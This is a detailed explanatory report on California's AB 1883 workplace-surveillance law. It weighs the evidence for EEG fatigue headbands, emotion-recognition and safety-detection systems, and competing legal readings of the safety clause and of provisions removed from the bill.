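*SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015) presents the fuller results in a translated University of Chile assessment. Daniel Bongers was chief technology officer of EdanSafe, the company then behind the headband. The Chilean researchers examined the most serious episodes in the Monash data, in which a person missed at least four responses in a row and had probably fallen asleep. These made up 6.25 percent of the data. At the higher of two alarm thresholds, SmartCap detected 94.74 percent of these episodes (its sensitivity) and stayed silent in 82.11 percent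 of the cases without one (its specificity).

With those figures, the device would raise many false alarms because the episodes were rare. In 1,000 measurements there would be about 63 episodes, and the device would catch 59 of them. It would also raise an alarm in about 168 of the other 937 cases, so about 74 percent of its alarms would be false. Its overall accuracy would be about 83 percent. The published percentages also exactly match 18 detections out of 19 episodes in a set of 304 measurements. Larger multiples would fit too, but the headline figure may rest on very few events.

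Episodes are probably even rarer among working drivers. If they made up 1 percent of cases, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity. But the Chilean researchers warned against applying the laboratory figures directly to the product. The analysis averaged scores over a minute and used an extra level for sleep, while the product has its own confirmation steps. An alarm can also be useful without a lapse, because a driver may be dangerously tired and still respond in time.

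The Chilean team ran its own test with 15 volunteers, seven of whom had slept four hours at most. They wore SmartCap and a medical EEG device at the same time for 20 minutes, and the two signals matched well except at the lowest frequencies. Data from a Chilean mine and from the mining company Rio Tinto also showed the daily rhythm that sleep research predicts. These results are good evidence that the headband records brain activity, but weaker evidence that its alarms come at the right moments.

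Other studies of simple EEG devices at work have also been small. *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* (2026) lists earlier studies of oil workers, construction workers, equipment operators and crane drivers, with 12 to 16 participants each. Several checked the device against workers' own ratings of their sleepiness, which tired people often misjudge.

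EU-OSHA reports that one mining company made the SmartCap headband mandatory for operators of its 83 haul trucks in 2012 and that fatigue incidents fell to almost zero. The case study has no comparison group, and the mine was already running a wider fatigue program. *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* (Bongers, 2017) acknowledged that the industry had no standard way to validate such devices in the field. The headband plausibly prevents some crashes, but the evidence does not show how many.

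### What Emotiv measures

Emotiv makes broader claims for the same kind of signal. Its software turns EEG from its headsets into scores for states such as stress, excitement, engagement and focus. The company has also developed the MN8, earbuds with EEG sensors, partly for offices.

The headsets can pick up real brain activity. Nicholas Badcock and colleagues, in *Validation of the Emotiv EPOC EEG Gaming System* (2013), recorded 21 adults with both an Emotiv headset and a laboratory system and found similar brain responses to sounds. It is much less clear whether the headsets can measure a worker's mental state during a normal day. *A Systemic Review of Available Low-Cost EEG Headsets Used for Drowsiness Detection* (2020) describes an Emotiv-based detector that was up to 87.5 percent accurate, but that system also used a phone camera to track the wearer's eyelids. Several other Emotiv studies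 in the review reported no accuracy figure. Measurements of "engagement" are harder to check than measurements of drowsiness because engagement has few physical signs.

SmartCap Technologies says its device cannot tell whether someone is happy or sad, so the ban on emotion recognition probably does not apply to it. But an employer that used AI to score its staff's stress or excitement from an Emotiv headset would probably break both prohibitions.

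### How common these devices are

There is no reliable count of the workers who wore EEG devices in 2025 or 2026, in California or elsewhere. The Assembly committee called such tools "increasingly common in the workplace" but gave no figures. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, wrote in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) that more than 5,000 companies used SmartCap. That figure doesn't show how many employees at each company wore one or how many of the companies operate in California.

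Other accounts suggest more limited use. Bongers wrote in 2017 of "moderate adoption" of fatigue monitors of all kinds, mostly in mining, and said the main obstacle was worker acceptance. EU-OSHA found the same obstacle in 2024. Workers feared that the headband would collect more from their brains than their fatigue level, or that they would "get tired and get fired." A technical executive told the agency that some employers saw no return in the headband and preferred to spend the money on technology such as cameras. EEG monitoring is therefore probably established as a niche product in mining and heavy transport and rare in other workplaces. The ban on neural data will affect far fewer employers next year than the ban on emotion recognition, which also covers ordinary office and call-center software.

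### What counts as neural data

The definition in section 1580 covers only information that comes from measuring central or peripheral nervous-system activity and is not inferred from nonneural information.

The peripheral nervous system connects the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. Some of its nerves carry sensations, some move muscles, and others control automatic functions such as heartbeat, sweating and pupil width. Almost everything a wearable can measure therefore depends partly on nerves. If the definition had only its first condition, it could arguably cover an ordinary fitness watch.

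The second condition prevents this. A watch might report that an employee's "nervous system activation" is high, but it infers this from the timing of heartbeats, which is information about the heart. SmartCap infers its fatigue score from brain signals, so the second condition does not exclude the score.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | Is it neural data? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain waves | Voltages from brain cells | Yes |
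| Muscle-signal wristband | Voltages in muscles as nerves activate them | Arguable |
| Skin conductance | How easily current passes through sweaty skin | Probably not |
| Heart-rate variability | Changes in the time between heartbeats | Probably not |
| Camera-based eye tracking | Images of the eyelids, pupils and gaze | No |

**Muscle signals.** Wristbands such as the Neural Band, which Meta sells with its display glasses, detect electrical activity in the forearm (electromyography) and turn it into commands for a computer. A vendor could argue that the electricity comes from muscle, which is not part of the nervous system. The opposing argument is that a muscle fiber normally fires when a motor nerve triggers it, so the recording closely follows the nerve's activity. Heart rate is a much less direct measure of nerve activity, since the heart can beat without input from nerves. A warehouse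 that gave its pickers such wristbands to control their scanners could be collecting neural data without trying to learn anything about the pickers.

The drafting history of AB 1883 supports excluding skin conductance and heart rate from the definition of neural data, because the March version listed both as signals for emotion recognition and dealt with neural data separately. Even if they are excluded, an employer that uses AI to infer anger or fear from skin conductance still breaks the ban on emotion recognition. Eye-tracking cameras are the easiest to exclude, since they record images of the body's surface.

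The law is uncertain mainly because it does not define "nonneural." Montana's 2025 law on neural data defines it as the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and motor activity. A California court could adopt the same definition, which would help makers of muscle-signal wristbands, but it is not required to.

Barnes & Thornburg's legal summary for employers (2026) quotes only the first condition, which makes the ban look wider than it is, while HR Dive's gives both. Researchers also disagree about whether the law should single out neural data. In *Beyond Neural Data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Farahany argue that heart rate, eye movements and other signals can also reveal mental states, and that the law should protect all of them when companies use them to infer those states. The trade group TechNet took nearly the opposite position in 2024,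 objecting that including the peripheral nervous system would cover almost any technology that records human behavior.

### The 2024 privacy law behind the definition

TechNet was responding to SB 1223, a bill by Senator Josh Becker that Newsom signed in September 2024. The bill added neural data to the "sensitive personal information" that the California Consumer Privacy Act protects. AB 1883 copies SB 1223's definition of neural data almost word for word, replacing "consumer" with "employee," so courts and agencies will probably interpret the two definitions the same way.

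SB 1223 took effect on January 1, 2025, and already applies to employees of the larger businesses that the privacy act covers. As with other personal data, a truck driver at one of these companies has the right to see brain recordings and ask the employer to correct or delete them. The employer must give notice when it collects the data and may not punish the driver for using these rights. The driver can also tell the company to limit its use of sensitive data to certain necessary purposes.

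None of this lets the driver refuse to wear the headband. The privacy act does not require the employer to get consent before collecting neural data, and state regulations let a business keep using sensitive data to ensure people's physical safety even after someone asks it to limit that use.

The older privacy act is broader than AB 1883. It also protects job applicants and independent contractors, according to the Senate Labor committee's analysis on CalMatters, and it applies whether or not the employer uses AI.

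### Brain recordings without AI

AB 1883 bans collecting neural data only when the tool uses AI. SmartCap meets this condition by its maker's description. The maker says that neural networks produce the score and that people often call such techniques artificial intelligence.

Section 1581's ban might not cover a simpler headband. Suppose a trucking company records its drivers' raw brain waves and pays a sleep specialist to read them at the end of the week. The headband collects neural data, but no AI is involved, so the ban does not apply. The same is arguably true of a device that sounds an alarm whenever the ratio of slow to fast waves passes a fixed number. If the company later runs the recordings through AI software, a court could treat the headband and the software as a single system, which would be banned.

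SmartCap Technologies says its device discards the raw EEG after each calculation, so the employer receives only fatigue levels. The company with the sleep specialist keeps complete brain recordings, which could reveal much more about a driver's health. Yet the law may ban SmartCap's device and allow the other company's.

The act probably covers SmartCap even though the raw signal is discarded. The act does not define "collecting," but the headband has to gather brain signals to produce a score. The score is also information from measuring the brain, and the employer keeps it.

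Wenco would have a better argument based on the ambiguous word "for" in section 1581. If "for" describes what the AI does, the ban may not cover SmartCap, because its electrodes collect the data and its AI only interprets them. The ban does cover SmartCap if "for" describes what the employer does with the tool. The second reading is more natural for neural data, because hardware usually collects the data, so the first reading would leave the ban with almost nothing to prohibit.

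### Is a fatigue headband now illegal?

If a California quarry required its haul-truck drivers to wear SmartCap after January 1, 2027, the quarry would be an employer, the drivers would be employees, and the headband uses AI and collects neural data. Federal mine-safety rules would not help the quarry, because section 1583 does not exempt quarrying. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on the safety clause, section 1581(b).

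SmartCap is arguably illegal under AB 1883. Barnes & Thornburg reads the safety clause as protecting safety tools only if they fall outside the bill's two prohibitions, and SmartCap does not. The Assembly committee also described SmartCap as a safety tool but still used it as an example of the practices the bill was aimed at. At the time, the safety clause expressly excluded AI that made inferences from neural data. The July rewrite removed those words but added a reference to the prohibitions, which may have been a shorter way of saying the same thing.

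Oakland Privacy, which supports the bill, told the committee that other methods could do the same jobs just as well. A quarry could use cameras that detect closing eyes, or change its shifts so that drivers are less tired.

**The case that the device is legal**

*California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) tells employers they can still use AI surveillance for safety, and HR Dive reads the clause similarly. On this view, the Legislature removed the words that excluded neural data because it wanted to allow devices like this one. The clause would also achieve nothing if it protected only tools already legal.

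SmartCap Technologies, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, argues that the camera-based alternatives miss tired drivers and raise false alarms in glare, poor light and dust, which is common in quarries. A driver who falls asleep in a loaded haul truck can kill people, so a court may be reluctant to find a ban on a device that could prevent this unless the Legislature clearly stated one.

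Both readings are reasonable, so a quarry that keeps using the headband takes a legal risk. A headband that warns the driver, and calls a supervisor only when the driver cannot recover, fits the words "to ensure safety" fairly well. The quarry would have a harder time defending its use of the device if it also tracks drivers' commutes or uses months of scores to decide whom to dismiss. EU-OSHA reports that between 4 and 7 percent of a workforce typically accounts for 75 percent of risk events, and that the alarms can lead workers to discover they have sleep apnea, a treatable breathing disorder. An employer could use that information to help those drivers get treatment or to dismiss them.

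## Safety systems that detect aggression, distress or fatigue

The safety clause may decide whether a quarry can use a fatigue headband, and it also affects much more common equipment, including security cameras, microphones and dashcams. Opponents of AB 1883 argued that a ban on emotion recognition would stop employers from using these systems to protect people. Two of them argued this before the Senate Privacy committee on June 29, 2026, after Assembly member Bryan had agreed to narrow the bill.

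### The opponents' case

Andrea Lynch of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1883 conflicts with SB 553, the state's workplace-violence law. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), she said that SB 553 requires employers to have effective ways to alert employees to a threat in real time. Many employers, she said, use AI security systems that detect raised voices, distress and escalating aggression to alert staff before a situation turns violent. She argued that AB 1883 prohibits this kind of emotional inference and would therefore "ban the exact safety mechanisms SB 553 requires employers to have."

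Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which has more than 200 member companies based in California, gave examples of events that can trigger an alert:

- a call for help in a place such as a parking garage or college campus
- aggressive behavior toward hospital nurses
- an assault on an employee
- the start of a fight between students at school
- visible signs of medical distress, such as heat exhaustion or a fall

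Parker said that these systems let people respond during an emergency, while an ordinary camera only records it. They operate where employees mix with patients, students or customers, so an employer cannot easily exclude its own staff from the monitoring. He wanted the bill to state that it did not prohibit any tool for workplace safety or violence prevention, and he said this would not change the bill's stated aims.

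Legislative staff had also written, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's April analysis (reproduced by CalMatters), that an employer could face enforcement for using an AI security camera that can detect a person's "unease." The County of Fresno wrote that the bill would make it harder to respond to threats of workplace violence.

Unlike Parker, the California Nurses Association, which represents workers like those in the hospital example, supported AB 1883. The California Hospital Association opposed it.

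### What SB 553 requires

SB 553, by Senator Dave Cortese, requires most California employers to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence. The requirement is in section 6401.9 of the Labor Code and took effect on July 1, 2024. The plan must explain how employees can report threats without retaliation, how the employer will find and correct hazards, and how it will respond to emergencies. Employers must also train their staff and keep a log of violent incidents.

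Lynch was referring to the part about emergencies, which requires effective ways to tell employees that a violent emergency is happening, where it is and what kind it is. An alarm, a loudspeaker announcement or a group text message can do this. Someone who sees a fight can start the alert by pressing a button. The section does not require automatic detection and does not mention AI or emotions, so AB 1883 does not ban anything that SB 553 requires.

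A more modest version of Lynch's argument is stronger. SB 553 requires procedures for potential as well as actual emergencies, and it lets employers choose their own methods. AB 1883 may rule out one method, software that warns of violence by judging how angry someone sounds. Employers that rely on such software would need another way to get early warnings.

Hospitals mostly follow an older state regulation on workplace violence, section 3342 of Title 8, because SB 553 exempts health care facilities that comply with it. That regulation requires an alarm system or another effective way for staff to summon help, and a panic button can meet this requirement too.

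Cortese sat on the Senate Labor committee and voted for AB 1883 on July 1, two days after Lynch's testimony. His vote suggests that he saw no serious conflict between AB 1883 and his own law, though it does not settle how the two fit together.

### The replies from Cabaldon and Bryan

Senator Cabaldon, the Privacy committee's chair, answered that an employer doesn't need to know anyone's emotional state to act when someone is throwing a punch. But he called the remaining questions about other safety laws important and asked Bryan to keep working on them.

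His answer works well for most of Parker's list. A person in the room could see or hear a punch, a fall or a shout of "help", and a system can report them without naming a feeling. His answer works less well for Lynch's example, because she wanted an alert before the punch. Even then, a system could look for behavior that often comes before violence, such as shouting, shoving or raising a fist. But some warning signs may be only in a person's tone, and a system that uses them is much closer to emotion recognition.

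Bryan closed by paraphrasing Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who give up essential liberty for temporary security deserve neither. He said the narrowed bill covered only the "most invasive, least reliable, and most discriminatory tools available today." He did not discuss any of the systems Lynch and Parker had listed, or say whether he thought the bill allowed them.

### Listening for screams and aggression

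An audio detector turns sound from a microphone into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. As in call-center software, a model trained on labeled clips then scores the sound, in this case for categories such as screams, breaking glass and ordinary conversation. A high enough score triggers an alert.

Screams are easier to define than most emotions. Luc Arnal and colleagues found in *Human Screams Occupy a Privileged Niche in the Communication Soundscape* (2015) that a scream's loudness fluctuates about 30 to 150 times a second, which listeners hear as roughness. Ordinary speech has much less of this roughness, so software can look for a scream without deciding whether the person is afraid, angry or joking.

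Some companies claim their products can detect "aggression," which is harder. For *Aggression Detectors* (2019), Jack Gillum and Jeff Kao of ProPublica tested a detector made by the Dutch company Sound Intelligence, using recordings and students in schools. Coughing, laughter and a loud comedian set it off, but it missed some of the students' screams. The software seemed to treat rough, strained sounds as aggressive whatever the context.

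ProPublica tested one product several years ago, and newer models are probably better. But independent tests of commercial detectors are rare, and ProPublica's results show that a system can detect a type of sound fairly consistently and still be wrong about what it means. HR Dive quotes a University of Michigan researcher who wrote in 2025 that emotion AI's ability to measure emotions "remains controversial and contested."

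### Watching for fights and falls

Many video systems find each person in the picture and estimate the positions of the head and of joints such as the shoulders and hips. They then follow these points from frame to frame. If someone's hips drop quickly and the body stays horizontal, the system reports a fall. To detect fights, developers usually train a neural network on clips of people fighting and of people doing other things. The network learns which movements tend to occur in a fight, so it can detect one without inferring what anyone feels.

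In *RWF-2000* (2021), Ming Cheng, Kunjing Cai and Ming Li introduced a widely used test for these systems. It consists of 2,000 five-second clips from surveillance cameras, half of them violent. Their model classified about 87 percent of the test clips correctly.

A system that wrongly flagged 13 percent of peaceful clips would not be good enough for an alarm, because real cameras record very little violence. A camera that runs all day produces 17,280 five-second clips, so the system would raise more than 2,200 false alarms a day. Even at one mistake per 1,000 clips, each camera would raise about 17 a day. Vendors can reduce the number by raising the alert threshold or requiring several suspicious clips in a row, but the system may then respond later or miss short attacks. Models have also improved since 2021.

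Fall detection has a similar problem. In *Camera-Based Fall Detection Using Real-World Versus Simulated Data* (2016), Glen Debard and colleagues found that methods that worked well on acted falls did much worse on real falls by older people. Actors tend to fall in full view of the camera, while real falls may happen behind furniture or in poor light. An employer should therefore ask how a product performed in a workplace like its own, and how many false alarms it raised per day.

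The consequences of a false alarm depend on the system. If a fall detector mistakes a worker tying a shoe for an injured one, someone walks over to check. If an aggression detector mistakes a loud worker for a violent one, a guard may confront that person, and the employer may keep a record of the incident.

### Watching the driver

In-cab cameras use infrared light to see a driver's face at night. Software locates the eyelids and pupils and estimates which way the head is pointing. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils. The system sounds an alarm when PERCLOS passes a limit or a single closure lasts too long.

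The software detects distraction more directly, by measuring how long the driver looks away from the road. It may also check for a phone in the driver's hand.

The evidence for PERCLOS is fairly good. David Dinges and Richard Grace, in *PERCLOS* (1998), reported on a study in which sleep-deprived people repeatedly took a reaction-time test. PERCLOS tracked their lapses of attention more closely than the study's other drowsiness measures, including some based on brain waves. But it is still an indirect measure. A driver can be dangerously tired with open eyes, and sunglasses or glare can hide the eyelids.

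Michael Fitzharris and colleagues studied a camera system in commercial trucks in *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue* (2017). Fatigue events fell by about 66 percent when the system warned the driver, and by about 95 percent when it also notified the trucking company. The study measured signs of fatigue rather than crashes, and one author worked for the camera's manufacturer. Still, the results are stronger evidence of a safety benefit than a vendor's accuracy figure, because they show that drivers and companies responded to the alerts.

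Distraction alerts have drawn more complaints. In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers told Lauren Kaori Gurley of Vice that AI cameras in their vans had penalized them when they looked at a side mirror or another car cut them off. Their accounts do not show how often this happened. In the mirror cases, the camera may have measured the head movement correctly, and the error was in treating it as unsafe driving.

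### How the safety clause changed

AB 1883 had no safety clause when it reached its first committee in March. CalMatters has every later version of the text, and the comparison below traces the clause through them.

| Version | Safety wording in section 1581 |
|---|---|
| March 12 | None |
| April 13 | Allows tools that ensure safety, unless they use AI to make inferences from emotions, faces, gait or neural data, or about protected status or activity |
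| May 18 | The same, but without the reference to faces |
| July 2 | Allows tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two prohibitions |
| August 13 | No change |
| August 21 | No change to the clause, but the ban now covers AI used "for" emotion recognition instead of AI "capable of" it |

The April clause let employers use surveillance tools for safety, but not if the tools relied on AI that made inferences from emotions. Parker objected to that limit on June 29, saying that an exception leaving out some safety technologies "defeats the purpose of it." On July 2 the Senate removed the limit and inserted the wording that is now law.

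The summaries at the top of the bill also cause confusion. The Legislative Counsel, the office of lawyers who draft bills for the Legislature, writes one, called a digest, for each version. According to the July 2 digest, the bill exempted a tool "to the extent that its use is to ensure safety," with no further condition mentioned. The August 13 digest no longer included those words.

The Senate did not remove a safety exemption in August, although the change between the two digests could suggest that it did. Section 1581(b) is identical in both versions of the bill. The final digest says only that the ban has "certain exceptions." The office may have decided that its July summary overstated the safety exemption, or it may have been tidying a sentence that also covered the separate exemption for aircraft and defense work. A digest is not part of the law, although courts sometimes use it as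 evidence of what legislators meant.

### Two readings of the final clause

The difficulty is deciding how much of the clause the words "if it does not meet the specifications" apply to.

**The broad reading**

On this reading, an employer may use any tool to ensure safety, even one that infers emotions or collects neural data. The condition applies only to tools the employer uses "otherwise," meaning for other purposes.

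The grammar supports the broad reading. The condition comes directly after "otherwise," and a comma separates both from "to ensure safety." Courts usually apply a condition to the words just before it unless something else in the law suggests a different reading. The July amendment also supports the broad reading. The Senate deleted an explicit limit on safety tools three days after Parker complained about it and Cabaldon asked for more work on safety. The July digest described the result as an exemption.

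**The narrow reading**

On this reading, the condition applies to the whole clause, so an employer may use a surveillance tool for safety or any other reason as long as the tool does neither of the two forbidden things.

This would make the clause unnecessary, because section 1581 does not prohibit such tools. But legislators sometimes add a sentence only to reassure people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the Legislature added the April clause "to make it clear that surveillance technology was not banned." Part of the clause is also unnecessary on the broad reading, because it permits tools that were never prohibited.

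The Assembly's final analysis also supports the narrow reading. It lists the Senate's changes in detail, including the county where someone can file a case, but does not mention the safety clause. If the Senate had turned a limited exception into a complete exemption for safety tools, staff would probably have told members before the August 30 vote. The Senate's August 24 list of opponents still included the Security Industry Association, but not more than a dozen other groups that were on the Senate Labor committee's July list. This may mean the association did not think the July rewrite protected its members' products, but the evidence is weak because the list gives no reasons.

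The broad reading could also undermine the law's purpose, because it might allow an employer to read its staff's emotions whenever it claimed to be preventing burnout, accidents or violence. California courts generally interpret laws that protect workers generously and exceptions to them narrowly. Even if a court adopted the broad reading, it would probably require the employer to show that safety was the real purpose.

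**What lawyers and legislative staff wrote**

Barnes & Thornburg adopts the narrow reading, as does *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026), an article for the insurance industry. Rosanes writes that employers can keep using monitoring tools for safety if the tools do nothing the bill prohibits. Santiago's article for employers and HR Dive's coverage both lean toward the broad reading.

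No official analysis explains the safety clause as enacted. The detailed descriptions of the clause, including the Senate Labor committee's on July 1, all concern the earlier wording. The Senate's floor analyses after July 2 mention only that the bill has "specified exemptions."

The broad reading fits the grammar better, but the narrow one better matches legislative staff's description of the bill. The narrow reading is the safer assumption for an employer that wants to avoid a dispute, unless a court or the Labor Commissioner decides otherwise.

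### Is fatigue an emotional state?

Whether fatigue counts as an emotional state matters for drowsiness cameras only if the safety clause is read narrowly. Under that reading, a camera that infers fatigue breaks the law if fatigue is an emotional state. If it is a physical condition, the ban does not apply and the employer does not need the safety clause.

Fatigue is arguably an emotional state. The Profile of Mood States, a questionnaire that psychologists have used for decades, measures fatigue alongside anger, tension and depression. Some theories of emotion place tiredness on the same scale of arousal as excitement and calm. The April amendment removed the bill's definition of emotion recognition, so nothing in the statute rules out this reading.

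The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that fatigue is not an emotion. Most people would call someone who has been awake for 20 hours tired, whether that person is happy or sad. When Bryan gave examples of the technologies in the bill, he also mentioned tired workers as an example for neural monitoring, not emotion recognition. The European Union's AI Act states that fatigue is not an emotion. California's law has no such sentence, but a court would probably reach the same result.

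A drowsiness camera is therefore probably legal on either reading. It measures eyelids instead of nerve signals, so it avoids the main legal problem with brain-wave headbands, which is that they collect neural data. Danielle Ochs, an employment lawyer at Ogletree Deakins quoted by Rosanes, cited tools that detect distracted or fatigued driving as an example of what the bill's opponents wanted to protect.

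### Applying both readings

The table assumes that an employer uses each system on its employees and that the federal exemption does not apply.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Panic button | Legal | Legal |
| Alarm that sounds above a fixed loudness | Legal | Legal |
| AI that detects screams or the word "help" | Probably legal | Legal |
| AI that detects fights or falls | Legal | Legal |
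| AI that scores aggression from tone of voice | Probably banned | Legal if used for safety |
| Camera that flags an employee's unease | Banned | Legal if used for safety |
| Camera that detects drowsiness or distraction | Probably legal | Legal |
| Dashcam that labels the driver angry | Banned | Legal if used for safety |

The readings differ only on systems that infer emotions. Nearly everything on Parker's list can work without inferring emotions, so the ban threatens fewer safety systems than he and Lynch suggested.

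Suppose an emergency department installs a microphone system that scores every voice for aggression. The vendor could argue that aggression is a behavior, since a person can attack someone without being angry. The bill's drafting history partly supports this argument, as it does for software that scores empathy. But the unions' letter cited software that wrongly tags speech as "aggressive" as an example of faulty emotion recognition, and staff quoted it in several analyses. If the system calculates the score from tone of voice, the vendor would struggle to show that it does not infer anger.

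On the narrow reading, it may not help the hospital to argue that it wants to identify angry patients rather than nurses, because the microphones pick up nurses too and section 1581 refers to "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a patient's. On the broad reading, the hospital could use the detector to send help to a nurse. But if managers later used the scores to decide which nurses had a bad attitude, they could no longer say that this use was to ensure safety.

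A camera in a delivery van that measures eyelid closure and warns a drowsy driver is probably legal on both readings. If the company also turns on a feature that labels drivers as angry, perhaps to prevent road rage, the narrow reading bans that feature. The broad reading allows it if the company uses it to prevent crashes, but not to find drivers who seem unhappy with their jobs.

Newer security camera systems can use general-purpose AI models to write alerts in ordinary language. An alert might read "an agitated employee is approaching the front desk," even if the employer asked only about threats. The law is unclear about this, just as it is about a call summary that includes an unrequested remark on an agent's mood. The employer can reduce the risk by telling the model to describe only actions and objects, such as a raised fist or a knife. Guards would also find these alerts more useful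 because they could check them against the video.

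## Union-risk scores, facial recognition and gait analysis, which were dropped from the bill

Until July 2, 2026, AB 1883 would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to find out who was organizing a union, guess a worker's religion or disability, or draw conclusions from how someone walks. It would also have limited facial recognition. The signed law restricts these uses only if the tool also recognizes emotions or collects neural data. Other laws restrict some of them, mostly by limiting what an employer may do with the results.

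### How the prohibitions changed

The table compares the versions of the bill posted on CalMatters. The prohibitions in the March version were already in the bill as introduced in February, and the March 12 amendment only reworded the list of public employers.

| Use of a surveillance tool | March 12 | April 13 | May 18 | July 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating labor, safety or civil rights laws, or preventing compliance | Banned | Banned | Banned | Dropped |
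| Protected activity | No identifying, profiling or inferring | No inferring | No inferring | Dropped |
| Protected status | No inferring | No inferring | No inferring | Dropped |
| Facial recognition | Only to unlock devices or secure areas | Only to unlock devices or secure areas | No inferences for firing, deactivation or discipline | Dropped |
| Gait | No identifying workers | No inferences of any kind | No inferences of any kind | Dropped |
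| Emotion | No AI that reads bodily signals | No inferring, with or without AI | No inferring, with or without AI | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Neural data | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned if the tool uses AI |

Protected activity is conduct that the law shields from retaliation, such as organizing a union or reporting a violation. Protected status means the characteristics listed in the Fair Employment and Housing Act. Deactivation means cutting off a worker's access to an app that provides work.

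The April 13 amendment moved the bill from banning technologies to banning uses. Under the March version, an employer could not use a tool that incorporated gait recognition, even for another purpose. After the amendment, the ban applied only if the employer used the tool to infer something from a worker's gait. The amendment also removed language that expressly covered systems for watching the public that could also passively record workers.

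Even the longer list did not include immigration status, although some supporters wrote, in a letter that Senate staff quoted, that the bill would stop employers from inferring it. The bill relied on the list in section 12940 of the Government Code, which includes ancestry and national origin.

The bill at first protected "workers," including independent contractors who provided services "to, or through" a business. The word "through" would probably have covered drivers who find customers on an app. Andrea Lynch of the California Chamber of Commerce objected on June 29 that covering contractors would rewrite freely negotiated private contracts. That argument is stronger for a consultant than for a driver who has to accept a platform's standard terms. The Senate removed contractors from the bill on August 13 and the word "worker" on August 21.

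### Why the July news was out of date

Senator Cabaldon announced the largest cut at a hearing on June 29, before KALW reported on the bill on July 1. He said that the provisions on facial recognition and other limits "would not be in the bill any longer," according to the transcript on CalMatters. The Labor committee still had to adopt the change, so the new text didn't appear until July 2.

Anyone who looked up the bill on July 1 would therefore have found the May version. Even the Labor committee's analysis listed the old prohibitions in full before explaining that Bryan had agreed to remove most of them.

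Staff did not explain why each item was dropped. Cabaldon's doubts about AI that judges emotions help explain why the ban on it survived, but not why the ban on inferring union activity was dropped. Accuracy is not the main problem with inferring union activity, because an employer that wants to stop a union would find an accurate prediction more useful than a poor one.

### Predicting where workers will unionize

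Bryan gave three examples of companies that track or predict union activity: Whole Foods, Google and the survey company Perceptyx. The March committee analysis on CalMatters cites a 2021 *Newsweek* article for the first two and an academic study for Perceptyx. The analysis includes no replies from the companies.

**Whole Foods.** In April 2020, Hayley Peterson of *Business Insider* used internal documents to reveal that the grocery chain, which Amazon owns, had a "heat map" showing which stores were most likely to unionize. It was meant to help managers deal with problems at those stores early. Whole Foods scored its stores on more than two dozen measures. Some described the surrounding area, such as the local unemployment rate and the distance to the nearest union. Others described the store, including its pay, sales and racial diversity, or came from staff surveys. Whole Foods responded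 that it recognized employees' right to decide about a union, but that it and most of its employees preferred a direct relationship.

Union drives are rare, so a map like this would mostly flag stores where none is coming. Suppose a hypothetical chain has 500 stores, and five will hold a union vote next year. If its map marks 50 stores as high risk, including four of those five, 46 of the 50 warnings are false. The employer may not mind, because it can send managers to all 50 stores. It might fix a broken air conditioner there, or it might have a supervisor watch workers more closely.

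**Google.** The committee analysis describes a system that alerts management to internal meetings of 100 or more employees, "partially to weed out employee organizing." The claim goes back to an October 2019 Bloomberg report by Ryan Gallagher about a browser extension on employees' computers. In an internal memo, employees wrote that the extension would report anyone who created a calendar event with more than 100 participants or 10 rooms, and that managers wanted early warning of organizing. Google called these claims "categorically false" and said the extension was meant to reduce calendar spam by showing a pop-up reminder to people who were about to add a meeting to many calendars.

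Both sides agreed that the extension reacted to large meetings but disagreed about whether it reported them and why. The Legislature's papers present the employees' suspicion as fact.

**Perceptyx.** Bryan's third example is a "union vulnerability index" that would help employers see which workers were most likely to unionize. The March analysis calls Perceptyx "a new AI tool," but it is a company that runs and analyzes employee surveys. The unions' letter says only that Perceptyx claims it could create such an index. The committee papers do not explain how the index would work or name an employer that has used it. They are evidence that a vendor saw a market for union prediction, but not that the product works or is common.

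### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

The study that staff cite for Perceptyx is mainly about Amazon. In *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), Teke Wiggin, a sociology researcher at Northwestern University, examined how the company opposed a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Workers there voted against the union by 1,798 to 738 in 2021. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections at private companies, ordered a second vote because of Amazon's conduct. The 2022 count was 993 to 875 against the union, with 416 disputed ballots. In November 2024 a judge at the agency ordered a third election. Amazon said that its workers had already made their choice twice and that it would appeal.

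Wiggin's study is a case study that draws on interviews, including with workers and organizers. It concerns algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, measures output and flags workers for discipline. Wiggin found that Amazon turned this system against the union in three ways:

- It used the devices that direct employees' work to campaign against the union.
- It relaxed the software's pressure on workers during the campaign, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting."
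- It took advantage of patterns of social media use that this style of management encouraged.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a campaign felt and what methods an employer used, but they cannot show how many votes those methods changed. One warehouse also may not be typical even of Amazon's warehouses.

The study also suggests that the deleted ban would not have covered many of the important ways employers can use tools that control work to influence a union election. An employer can send everyone the same message or ease everyone's quota without inferring who supports the union.

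### What the deleted ban would have covered

The ban on inferring "information about workers engaging in" protected activity might not have stopped Bryan's examples. The Whole Foods map estimated how likely a store was to unionize, without identifying anyone who was organizing, and a court might have decided that the bill covered only activity already under way. Google said its extension only counted invitations. The clearest violation would have been software that reads employees' messages and lists likely organizers.

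Opponents worried about ordinary equipment. The April analysis on CalMatters quotes a business coalition that said a camera "cannot turn itself off during a strike," or when two employees choose to meet in an open area. Employees may also discuss protected activity over company email, which the employer stores and scans for security. Local governments had a similar worry about badges and chat platforms, which passively collect information about workers.

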